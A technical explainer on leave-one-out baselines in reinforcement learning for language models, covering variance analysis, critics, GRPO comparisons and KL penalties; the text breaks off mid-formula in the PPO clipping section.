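# Leave-one-out advantage estimation for training language models by reinforcement learning, and the limits of its credit assignment over long sequences

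## What problem does a baseline solve when a language model learns from rewards?

Leave-one-out advantage estimation is a technique for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from scores called rewards. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. That average is a *baseline*, a number the program subtracts from a reward before using the reward to change the model. Baselines, which are decades older than language models, exist because the simplest method of learning from rewards is right on average but very noisy on any particular attempt.

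### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At position $t$, it takes in the history $h_t$, which is the prompt and everything generated since, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and samples the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, here tokens, is called a *policy*. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. One complete attempt at a prompt is a *trajectory* or episode. If the model can use tools, the trajectory also includes their replies, such as the output of a command, which the policy does not generate.

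In most of this training, the model receives a score only after it finishes an attempt. For a programming task, a test suite runs the finished code and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For a mathematics problem, a small program called a verifier compares the final answer with the known one. When no program can check the answer, such as when the goal is a helpful reply, developers use a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Each method yields a single *terminal reward* $R$. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) formalizes this by giving every token before the last a reward of exactly zero. In *Training LLMs using RL*, Feng compares this to teaching a fifth grader mathematics with a machine that checks only the answer in the blank and gives no credit for the working.

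### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R]$. The usual way to improve a neural network is to compute the gradient of the objective, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, and take a small step that way. Here there is an obstacle, because nobody can differentiate a test suite. The probability of each trajectory, however, does vary smoothly with $\theta$. Writing $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of trajectory $\tau$, and using the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

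$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum with one term for each token, plus terms for any replies from the environment. Those replies do not depend on $\theta$ once the history is fixed, so their gradients vanish. What remains is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big],\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t),$$

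where $a_t$ is the token chosen at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The vector $g_t$ is the *score*: the direction that makes that token more likely in that context.

REINFORCE estimates the gradient from sampled trajectories instead of computing the full expectation. Williams (1992) introduced it for small networks of random units in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, and proved that the average update points exactly along the gradient if every weight has the same learning rate. He extended the proof to episodes with a single reward at the end, as in language model training today. The original algorithm already included a baseline, since the "offset reinforcement" in the acronym REINFORCE means the reward minus a baseline.

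In each update, the model generates an attempt and the scorer returns the reward $R$. For every token in the attempt, the training program computes the parameter change that would have made that token more likely. It adds these changes together, multiplies the total by $R$ and moves the parameters a little in that direction. A positive reward makes every token in the attempt more likely and a negative one makes every token less likely, regardless of whether a particular token helped. The method still works given enough attempts, because tokens that help appear more often in attempts that score well, and the increases and decreases for the other tokens tend to cancel.

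### Why the raw estimate is noisy

The difficulty is the number of attempts needed. Consider a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, with rewards of 0 and 1. Nine attempts in ten have their scores multiplied by zero, so they contribute nothing to the update. Failed attempts become less likely only because the successful one becomes more likely and the probabilities must add up to one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that all-or-nothing rewards like these make the estimates vary more than rewards that cluster closely together.

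Now raise every reward by 10, so that a failure earns 10 and a success 11. The task has not changed, and neither has the true gradient. To see why, take the expected score at any position:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t\mid h_t]=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the constant multiplies the score, which averages zero. Han and Hu express the same fact by writing the policy gradient as the covariance between reward and score, which a constant shift in the reward cannot affect. The shift does change individual updates. If the constant is large and positive, a failure raises the probability of its own tokens almost as much as a success does, and the learning signal is the small difference between these two large, opposing effects.

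*ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The policy picks a good action (reward 1) with probability $p$ and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise. It has one parameter, and increasing it raises $p$. The score is $1-p$ after the good action and $-p$ after the bad one. At $p=\tfrac12$, the updates are as follows.

| Reward used in the update | After the good action | After the bad action | Average | Standard deviation |
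|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 or 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Either of these, minus its average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three rows have the same average, but the shift multiplies the standard deviation by 21 and the variance by 441, so a learner would need 441 times as many samples to estimate the gradient equally well. Subtracting the average reward removes all the noise, but only because this example is so simple and evenly balanced.

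The negative number in the second row causes a separate problem, because it is a step towards the bad action. Williams described how learning becomes a biased random walk when rewards are always positive and there is no baseline. It drifts towards the better action but has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. With any baseline between the two rewards, every step goes towards the better action.

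### The baseline and the advantage

With a baseline $b$, the update uses $R-b$ in place of $R$:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big].$$

The equality holds for the reason just given, provided that $b$ does not depend on the action it is used to evaluate. It may depend on the prompt, on earlier tokens, or on separate attempts at the same prompt. When $b$ is close to the expected reward, the difference estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the action or trajectory did than expected. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as a change from asking how good an outcome was to asking how good it was compared with expectation. On the prompt with a 10% success rate, a success now has weight 0.9 and each failure −0.1. On a prompt that the model solves nine times in ten, a success has weight 0.1 and a failure −0.9. Failures therefore affect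 the update, and on each of these prompts the less likely outcome has the weight that is larger in size.

Han and Hu give an exact expression for the noise that a badly placed baseline adds. Let $S=\sum_t g_t$ be the total score of a response and $m=\mathbb{E}[R]-b$ the gap between the mean reward and the baseline. For a fixed $b$ and $n$ independent samples, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(C+m^2\,\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2+2m\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\|S\|^2)\Big),$$

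where $C$ does not involve $b$. The middle term explains the explosion in the table, since it grows with the square of the gap. It also grows with $\|S\|^2$, which tends to be larger for longer responses, so a poor baseline costs more when the model writes at length.

The last term in the formula shows that the mean reward is not quite the best baseline. The best baseline is an average that gives more weight to responses with large scores, and it equals the mean only if reward and score size are uncorrelated. In the two-action example it is $1-p$, or 0.2 when $p=0.8$. The mean is then 0.6 too high, whereas a baseline of zero is only 0.2 too low, so using the mean gives nine times the variance of using no baseline. Pan and colleagues show that the mean increases the variance in this example whenever the success rate exceeds two thirds. Han and Hu suspect that the mean may be far from optimal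 for language models too, because length affects the size of the score and is often correlated with reward.

In practice the mean, or a prediction of it, still seems to help. Pan and colleagues found that a learned baseline reduced the variance of the first gradient step, measured on 4,096 trajectories, by roughly 30% in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reduction is modest, but rewards of 0 and 1 leave little room for a larger one. Their full method, which also subtracts predicted effects of individual tokens, brought the smallest model to 53.2% on the MATH500 problem set, compared with 29.5% for plain REINFORCE. The gap was smaller at 4 billion parameters, where the scores were 78.5% and 75.5%.

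*CoRPO* (2025) gives a dissenting account of why baselines help, drawing on theoretical work by Mei and colleagues. They found that the variance of a related estimator, the natural policy gradient, can remain unbounded with or without a baseline, and that reducing variance is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence. On this view, a baseline mainly controls how aggressive the updates are. Williams's random walk fits this view fairly well, because the baseline there changed which way each step went. Neither account gives a reason to train without a baseline.

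### The critic and what it costs

A baseline requires an estimate of the expected reward. A running average of past rewards takes the least compute, but prompts differ in difficulty, so a single average overstates the expected reward on hard prompts. The leave-one-out method instead averages the rewards of the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The older solution is a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the value $V(h_t)$, the expected terminal reward if the policy continues from history $h_t$. It gives a baseline for the prompt and a new one after every token.

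The critic is usually a second language model. In *T1* (2026), which trains models to work in a computer terminal, the critic has the same architecture and size as the policy but outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. It reads a finished trajectory in one pass and returns a value at every position. It is trained by regression to predict the rewards that attempts went on to receive. The correct values change as the policy changes, so the critic needs an update after each batch, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. *T1* also trains its critic for a full pass over the data before the first policy update.

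*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) compared training a critic with keeping it frozen, using a policy and critic of four billion parameters each. A network in training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including its gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen one takes 2. Freezing the critic cut the time per training step from 582 seconds to 421 and peak memory by 9.4 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs. Removing the critic entirely would save more. A smaller critic is a possible compromise, and *HiPER* (2026) found that a moderately smaller one remained competitive on simulated household tasks. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it is also inherently hard to predict the final reward from part of a response, especially when a model goes back and revises what it wrote earlier.

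Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in the early years of this training, uses the critic to give each token its own advantage, then takes several small steps on the same batch of trajectories. To stop those steps going too far, it tracks the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the trajectory was sampled. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit (often 20%), upward for a positive advantage or downward for a negative one, the token stops contributing to the update. PPO can also blend the reward with the critic's later predictions, which reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. In its usual form, PPO needs up to four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference copy that limits how far the policy drifts.

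The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods without a critic as the default for language models, whereas methods with a critic are the default elsewhere in reinforcement learning. But in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), PPO, which uses a critic, needed less compute than the critic-free method at small budgets, but not at large ones.

### One action or thousands?

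The choice between a critic and a simple average reflects two ways of describing text generation. In the token view, each token is an action and each history is a situation in which the policy must act, so a response of 5,000 tokens contains 5,000 decisions. In the whole-response view, the prompt is the only situation and the entire response is a single action.

The token view and the whole-response view give the same update when the reward is terminal and the baseline depends only on the prompt. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the score of the whole response is $\sum_t g_t$. The views differ in their baselines. On the token view, the baseline can also depend on the tokens generated so far. If a critic estimates the chance of success at 0.3 before a line of reasoning and 0.8 after it, the tokens of a successful attempt have an advantage of 0.7 at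 the start of that line and 0.2 once it is complete. The whole-response view has no intermediate states between the prompt and the finished response, so the baseline cannot change partway through.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* for the whole-response view in training on human preferences. They reasoned that partial responses earn no real reward, and that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, which keeps the noise tolerable. When they made PPO rely more on the critic's intermediate predictions and less on the final reward, the reward the model achieved fell steadily. This is evidence against replacing the outcome with a critic's predictions, but weaker evidence against using a critic purely as a baseline, since their best-performing setting still had one.

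If the whole response is treated as one action, it has a single advantage, $R-b$, which the update applies equally to every token. This is simple and needs no critic, but it becomes another source of noise as responses grow longer. Williams found episodic REINFORCE especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame evenly over everything that came before the reward.

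## How does the leave-one-out baseline work, and how much noise does it remove?

When every token in a trajectory shares one advantage, $R-b$, only the baseline $b$ remains to be chosen. The leave-one-out method samples $K$ trajectories independently for the same prompt and sets $b$ for each one to the average reward of the other $K-1$. Ahmadian and colleagues compare this average to a value function that has no parameters and is estimated afresh at every training step. They found it a much more effective baseline than a running average of past rewards. The method adds sampling time because the model must write several responses to each prompt.

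### From rewards to advantages

Let $R_i$ be the reward of trajectory $i$ and $S_i$ its total score, the sum of $g_t$ over its tokens. The advantage and the resulting gradient estimate are

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad \hat g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_i\,S_i .$$

Suppose the model attempts a programming task four times and only the first attempt passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The other three attempts all failed, so the baseline for the success is 0 and its advantage is 1. For each failure, the other three attempts include one success, so the baseline is 1/3 and the advantage is −1/3.

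The four advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group. With $c$ successes among $K$ attempts, each success has advantage $(K-c)/(K-1)$ and each failure has $-c/(K-1)$. If seven attempts out of eight succeed, the one failure has advantage −1 and each success has only 1/7.

Some rearranging turns the estimate into a sum over pairs of attempts:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)(S_i-S_j).$$

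Each pair moves the policy towards the better attempt and away from the worse one, in proportion to the difference in reward, so a pair with equal rewards has no effect.

### Why the estimate is right on average

The proof takes two facts. The attempts are independent, and the expected score of an attempt is zero. So for any other attempt $j\neq i$,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_j S_i]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\,\mathbb{E}[S_i]=0 .$$

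The baseline therefore adds nothing to the expected update, and the expectation of each term is $\mathbb{E}[R_iS_i]$, the true gradient. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the argument in this form. The argument holds for any $K$ of at least 2 and does not require the baseline to be accurate. When $K = 2$, the baseline is the reward of one other attempt, which is a poor guess at the expected reward, but the gradient estimate is still unbiased.

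The proof does not depend on what happens inside a trajectory. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same estimator for agents that search the web over several turns, where much of each trajectory is text that the policy did not write. The attempts do have to be independent, and a training system can accidentally break that condition. If the program keeps sampling until it finds a success, the size of the group depends on the rewards in it. If one attempt changes a database that another uses, the second attempt's reward depends on the first one's actions.

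### Including a trajectory in its own baseline

A simpler program would compute the group mean $\bar R$ once and subtract it from all $K$ rewards. This appears to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action it is used to judge, because $\bar R$ contains $R_i$. The damage turns out to be harmless. The other rewards sum to $K\bar R-R_i$, so

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{K\bar R-R_i}{K-1}=\frac{K}{K-1}\,\big(R_i-\bar R\big).$$

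The two versions differ only by a constant factor. In the example with four attempts, $\bar R$ is 1/4, and subtracting it gives 3/4 for the success and −1/4 for each failure. Multiplying these by 4/3 gives the leave-one-out values, 1 and −1/3.

Using the group mean without the factor therefore shrinks the expected gradient to $(K-1)/K$ of its true size without changing its direction. The reduction is a half at $K=2$ and an eighth at $K=8$. Han and Hu point out that the learning rate absorbs the difference in practice. That works as long as every prompt has the same group size. If discarding crashed attempts leaves some groups smaller than others, the smaller groups count for slightly less than they should.

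Han and Hu show that the leave-one-out estimate is exactly the sample covariance between reward and score, and the factor comes from that covariance's usual divisor of $K-1$ in place of $K$. They also show that subtracting the group's average score from each $S_i$, while leaving the rewards unchanged, gives the same estimate as the leave-one-out baseline for every possible sample. Subtracting both averages gives that estimate too.

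### How much noise the baseline removes

Most of the noise in $\hat g$ comes from large score vectors that point in many directions and nearly cancel on average. The weights $A_i$ that multiply these vectors scale the noise in the update, so the mean squared weight, $\mathbb{E}[A_i^2]$, is a useful measure of it.

Take rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$. Without a baseline the weight is the reward itself, and its mean square is $p$. Subtracting the true success rate would bring this down to $p(1-p)$. The leave-one-out baseline is only an estimate of the success rate, and its own variance is $p(1-p)/(K-1)$. Since it is independent of $R_i$, the two variances add:

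$$\mathbb{E}[A_i^2]=p(1-p)+\frac{p(1-p)}{K-1}=p(1-p)\,\frac{K}{K-1}.$$

Han and Hu give the exact variance of the whole estimate. If reward is independent of the size of the score, their expression simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{K}\left[p(1-p)\frac{K}{K-1}\,\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2-\frac{K-2}{K-1}\,\|\nabla J\|^2\right].$$

The second term is small whenever the true gradient is much shorter than a typical score, so the mean squared weight determines nearly all of the variance. For groups of eight it takes these values:

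| Success rate | No baseline | True success rate as baseline | Leave-one-out baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.103 |

With groups of eight, the baseline removes almost nine tenths of the noise on a prompt that the model usually solves, but slightly increases the noise on a prompt that it solves one time in twenty. The break-even point is $p=1/K$, or one success per group on average. Below that rate nearly every reward is zero, so zero is already a good baseline, and the average of the other seven rewards adds more variation than it removes. The leave-one-out weight is at most $K/(K-1)$ times the no-baseline weight, so the increase is never more than 14% for groups of eight.

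The same factor measures what is lost by estimating the success rate from so few attempts. Titsias and Shi (2021), in *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models*, prove that the variance of the leave-one-out estimate is never lower than the variance with the true expected reward as baseline. Han and Hu's formulas put the gap at

$$\frac{\|\nabla J\|^2+\mathrm{Var}(R)\,\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2}{K(K-1)},$$

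which falls roughly with the square of the group size. In terms of mean squared weight, the estimated baseline doubles the figure at $K=2$, adds a third at $K=4$ and adds 3% at $K=32$. Beyond eight or so attempts, a larger group reduces noise mainly because it averages over more trajectories, and very little because its baseline is better.

Even using the true expected reward as the baseline leaves a good deal of variance. Titsias and Shi got clearly lower variance on a test problem with 200 binary variables by adding corrections to the leave-one-out estimate. But their corrections use the derivative of the reward with respect to the sample, which does not exist when the reward comes from a test suite.

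The table also assumes that reward and score size are unrelated, which can be badly wrong. In the two-action example from *ABC*, the rare bad action has both the largest weight and the largest score. At a success rate of 0.9, subtracting the true mean makes the variance 64 times as high as with no baseline, whereas the table implies a tenfold reduction. A response of several thousand tokens probably comes much closer to satisfying this assumption, because its score is a sum over many tokens that successes and failures have in common. Pan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3 models also suggest that baselines reduce variance on average for real trajectories, though the mean could still be a bad choice for some prompts.

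### Silent groups

If all $K$ attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. Such a group is silent. For independent attempts with success rate $p$, the chance of a mixed group, which has at least one success and at least one failure, is

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K .$$

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate how likely a group is to contain both successes and failures when the model solves a task 5% of the time. The probability is 34% for a group of 8 and 81% for a group of 32. About two thirds of the groups of 8 therefore use computing time without teaching the model anything.

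The formula gives the same answer for $p$ and $1-p$, so a prompt tends to give no gradient both before the model can solve it and after the model has mastered it. When all $K$ responses to a hard prompt fail, the missing gradient is a real loss, though REINFORCE without a baseline would learn nothing either, because all its weights are zero. When all $K$ succeed, REINFORCE without a baseline would make them all more likely. That update is mostly noise if the model already solves the prompt reliably, so giving no gradient is close to the right response.

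When the success rate $p$ is small, a group needs about $\ln(0.1)/\ln(1-p)$ attempts to have a 90% chance of containing both a success and a failure. This is 45 attempts at a success rate of 5% and about 230 at 1%. Few training runs have enough compute to sample 230 attempts for every prompt.

Groups whose attempts all earn the same reward contribute no gradient, but they do not bias the estimate or reduce the expected update per attempt, because the estimator is unbiased at every group size. For example, 32 attempts at the same hard prompt could form one group of 32 or four groups of 8. At a success rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success is 81% either way. If exactly one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 1 in both arrangements. In the large group, the 31 failures each get an advantage of −1/31, whereas in the small groups only the 7 failures grouped with the success get a negative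 advantage, of −1/7 each. A single group of 8 has a 34% chance of containing a success, so the rise to 81% comes almost entirely from making four times as many attempts. The plain estimator keeps the expected update per attempt the same whether signals are rare or frequent, but also dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes this.

A group has no effect on the update when all its responses get the same reward, which is mainly a problem when rewards take only two values. When a reward model returns a number with many decimal places, as in training on human preferences, exact ties hardly ever occur and almost every group affects the update. But the differences in reward may be tiny or may reflect errors in the reward model, so a group that affects the update is not necessarily informative.

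### Where the estimator came from

The estimator comes from statistics. In *On Using Control Variates with Stochastic Approximation for Variational Bayes*, Salimans and Knowles (2014) fitted a simple probability distribution to one too complicated to compute with. Their gradient had the same form as a policy gradient, with the log-ratio of the two distributions in place of the reward. They noticed that this gradient was a covariance and estimated it with the ordinary sample covariance, which is the same as the leave-one-out estimate.

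Salimans and Knowles tested the baseline on a small logistic regression problem, with 50 samples per estimate and 100,000 repetitions. The mean squared error fell from 0.52 to 0.32 in one setting and from 2.26 to 0.83 in another. They treated this as a starting point, and further corrections reduced the error in the first setting to 0.006. Those corrections need an exact formula for how the scores vary together, which is available for a normal distribution but not for a language model.

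Mnih and Rezende (2016), in *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, used a leave-one-out baseline to address a credit assignment problem. They were training networks with discrete hidden variables on an objective that scored $K$ samples jointly. The obvious gradient estimate multiplied the gradient of every sample's log-probability by the same number, so a sample that explained the data badly received as much credit as one that explained it well. Their method, VIMCO, gave each sample its own baseline, computed from the other samples. They proved that this adds no bias by holding the other samples fixed, which makes the baseline a constant. Their objective was the logarithm of an average, and the baseline was the same logarithm with the sample's own term replaced by a mean of the others. A geometric mean worked slightly better than an arithmetic one. The method needed no learned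 parameters and added almost no computation.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling's workshop paper *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019) describes the version used in language model training, where the baseline is a plain average of the other rewards. They trained a network on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The network read the coordinates of 20 cities and produced a tour one city at a time, much as a language model produces tokens. Its only feedback was the length of the finished tour.

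The experiment compared four ways of estimating the gradient. Two sampled one tour per problem and took the baseline either from the rest of the batch or from a greedy tour, which the model built by always choosing the most likely next city. The other two sampled several tours per problem and used them as baselines for each other, either allowing repeated tours or ruling them out. Sampling several tours reached the same performance with significantly less data, and ruling out repeats helped further. Sampling several tours per problem also saved computation, because the part of the network that processes the problem had to run only once for all of them.

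Sampling without replacement makes the samples dependent, so the simple proof that the gradient estimate is unbiased no longer holds. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) derives weights that make the estimate unbiased again. This correction is useful when a model gives one output such high probability that independent sampling keeps producing it. Two long responses from a language model are rarely identical word for word, so independent sampling wastes few samples on repeats.

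Papers differ on who introduced the leave-one-out method. In their 2020 paper, Kool and colleagues credited the mean-of-the-others baseline to Mnih and Rezende. *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) credited the estimator to Salimans and Knowles and to Kool and colleagues' workshop paper. *VarGrad* also derives the leave-one-out estimate a second way, by taking half the sample variance of the log-ratios for a group of samples and differentiating it while holding the samples fixed.

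Richter and colleagues then asked how far this baseline is from the best possible one. Writing $s$ for the score of a single parameter, and translating their log-ratio into a reward, the best baseline for that parameter is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,s^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} .$$

The leave-one-out baseline equals the first term on average and omits the second. The omitted term is provably relatively small when the fitted distribution is very far from its target or very close to it, which covers the beginning and end of a successful fit. This result depends on the reward being a log-ratio of two distributions, so it does not carry over to a test suite that returns 0 or 1. With enough samples, the leave-one-out estimate also provably has no more variance than plain REINFORCE whenever the expected reward is closer to the best baseline than zero is. In the two-action example, this condition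 holds for success rates below two thirds, the same boundary that Pan and colleagues found.

### The constant that minimises variance

A single baseline for all parameters has a similar optimum. Only the term $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\|S\|^2]$ in the variance depends on $b$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2},$$

so each trajectory's reward counts in proportion to its squared score. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the optimal baseline for a broad class of problems, and showed that any other choice adds variance in proportion to a weighted squared distance from it. They described it as perhaps surprising that the average reward, by then the usual choice, could be suboptimal. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline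 for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had concluded that the best constant is the long-term average reward. Their result concerns a limiting case, in which the learner stops discounting future rewards, and it does not make the mean optimal for a group of finished responses.

Computing $b^*$ for a language model would require the size of each trajectory's gradient separately, whereas training software normally adds the gradients together as it goes. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, use length as a stand-in. They assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly at right angles to one another and that their sizes follow the same distribution. The squared score is then proportional to the number of tokens $\ell_i$, and the baseline becomes

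$$b=\frac{\sum_i \ell_i R_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}.$$

If the rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, and the success has 1,000 tokens while each failure has 3,000, the baseline is 0.1, compared with a group mean of 0.25. If the success has 3,000 tokens and each failure 1,000, the baseline rises to 0.5. In both cases the baseline moves towards the reward of the longer responses, whose larger scores would otherwise add the most noise.

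The right-angle assumption holds on average, because each token's score has mean zero whatever came before it, so the cross terms between tokens cancel in expectation. The assumption of equal sizes is harder to defend. A token that the model was almost certain to choose has a score close to zero, so a long response full of predictable text may have a smaller total score than a short one whose tokens were less predictable.

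Hao and colleagues' method, OPO, also includes each trajectory in its own baseline. Including it in the plain group mean only rescales the gradient. In OPO, the trajectory's length also affects the weights on all the other rewards, so the resulting bias is not a constant factor that adjusting the learning rate could correct. Leaving trajectory $i$ out of both sums would remove the bias with no drawback. In the first example above, the advantages would then be 1 for the success and −1/7 for each failure.

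The experiments trained OPO and GRPO from the same starting model, with eight sampled responses per question and one update per batch. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, OPO solved 68.5% of problems on a single attempt and GRPO solved 68.0%. On the 2025 exam, OPO solved 50.0% and GRPO 50.2%. OPO had a clearer lead when only one of 16 attempts had to be right, scoring 85.3% on the 2025 exam against GRPO's 81.3%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length weighting, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and OPO does not. The single-attempt scores differed by at most half a percentage point, and each method led on one exam, so they are little evidence that replacing the mean with a better constant matters much for the final model.

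## How is it built into a training algorithm, and how does it differ from GRPO?

The leave-one-out formula turns $K$ rewards into $K$ advantages. A training program has to produce those rewards first, and then use the advantages to update the model's parameters. RLOO and GRPO do nearly all of this the same way. They differ in how they scale the advantages and average the loss, which determines how much each prompt and token contributes to the update.

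### One training iteration

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of nine simulated consumer apps that an agent operates by writing Python code. Each iteration starts with 40 randomly chosen tasks. The model attempts each task six times, which gives 240 trajectories. Within a trajectory, the model writes code, the environment runs it and returns the output, and this repeats up to 40 times. Unit tests then check the state of the apps, and the reward is the fraction of tests that pass. The program computes the advantages within each group of six trajectories and updates the model.

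With one update per batch, the procedure looks like this:

```
repeat:
    batch = []
    for each prompt x in a random sample of prompts:
        run the policy K times on x, giving trajectories 1..K
        R[k] = reward of trajectory k
        for k in 1..K:
            A = R[k] - (sum(R) - R[k]) / (K - 1)
            add (trajectory k, A) to batch

    loss = 0
    for each (trajectory, A) in batch:
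        for each token in trajectory:
            if the policy wrote this token:        # the mask
                loss -= A * log_prob(token, given its history)
    loss = loss / size of batch
    change the parameters slightly to reduce the loss
```

The loss has a minus sign because training software minimises it, whereas the aim is to raise the expected reward. The program treats each advantage as a fixed number, so a gradient descent step on the loss follows the leave-one-out gradient estimate.

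The mask matters for agents because much of an agent's trajectory is text from the environment, such as search results and error messages. The policy gradient has no term for this text, but the model can still assign it a probability, so a program without the mask would include the environment's tokens in the sum. This would train the model to predict the environment's replies in successful attempts, which does not improve the model's own decisions.

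A few slow attempts can hold up a whole batch, so Chen and colleagues stop collecting once every task has at least four finished attempts and 90% of the total are in. This favors faster attempts, so the ones they keep are not quite a random sample of the policy's behavior. If slow attempts fail more often than fast ones, the group's average reward is a little too high. They also discard trajectories whose advantage is below 0.01 in absolute value, which saves computation and loses almost nothing.

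### Penalising drift from the original model

Developers often penalize the policy for moving too far from the starting model, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the policy generates. They can include the penalty in either the reward or the loss.

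RLOO normally puts it in the reward. In Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, part of the widely used TRL training library, the program adds up the log-ratios over the response and subtracts a multiple of the total:

$$R_i'=R_i-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)} .$$

It then computes leave-one-out advantages from $R_i'$, treating the penalty as a constant. Differentiating the penalty would only add $\beta$ times the score, which averages to zero, so omitting this term causes no bias.

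A penalty in the reward applies to the whole attempt, as the reward itself does. If one sentence strays far from the reference policy, every token in the attempt is penalized. The total penalty also grows with length. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05, the library's default according to *rloo trainer*, and the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token. An attempt that runs 2,000 tokens longer than the others then loses an extra 1.0, as much as it could gain from a correct answer.

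GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, with a separate term for each token. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* uses $u-\log u-1$, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token. This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and its gradient is $(1-u)\,g_t$. The penalty therefore pushes down the probability of any sampled token that is more likely under the policy than under the reference, whatever the advantage of its trajectory. It targets the tokens that drifted more precisely than the reward version does, but its gradient, averaged over the policy's choices, is that of the divergence from the reference to the policy, whereas the reward version penalises the divergence from the policy to the reference. The two divergences are nearly equal while the models are close.

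Many recent training runs omit the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to text on which a learned reward model is accurate. A rule-based verifier does not depend on such a model, and omitting the penalty saves the memory that the reference policy would use.

### Using a batch more than once

Generating trajectories is expensive, and RLOO uses each one for a single update. After that update the policy has changed, so the old trajectories no longer come from the distribution that the gradient formula assumes. Importance sampling corrects for this by reweighting each sample with the importance ratio, which for a token is

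$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the trajectory. If a token had probability 0.10 at sampling and has 0.11 now, its ratio is 1.1 and it counts 10% more.

An exact correction for a whole trajectory would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. PPO usually gives each token only its own ratio, which is an approximation that works while the policy has moved very little. To keep it there, PPO clips. Each token contributes

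$$\min\big(\rho_tA,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

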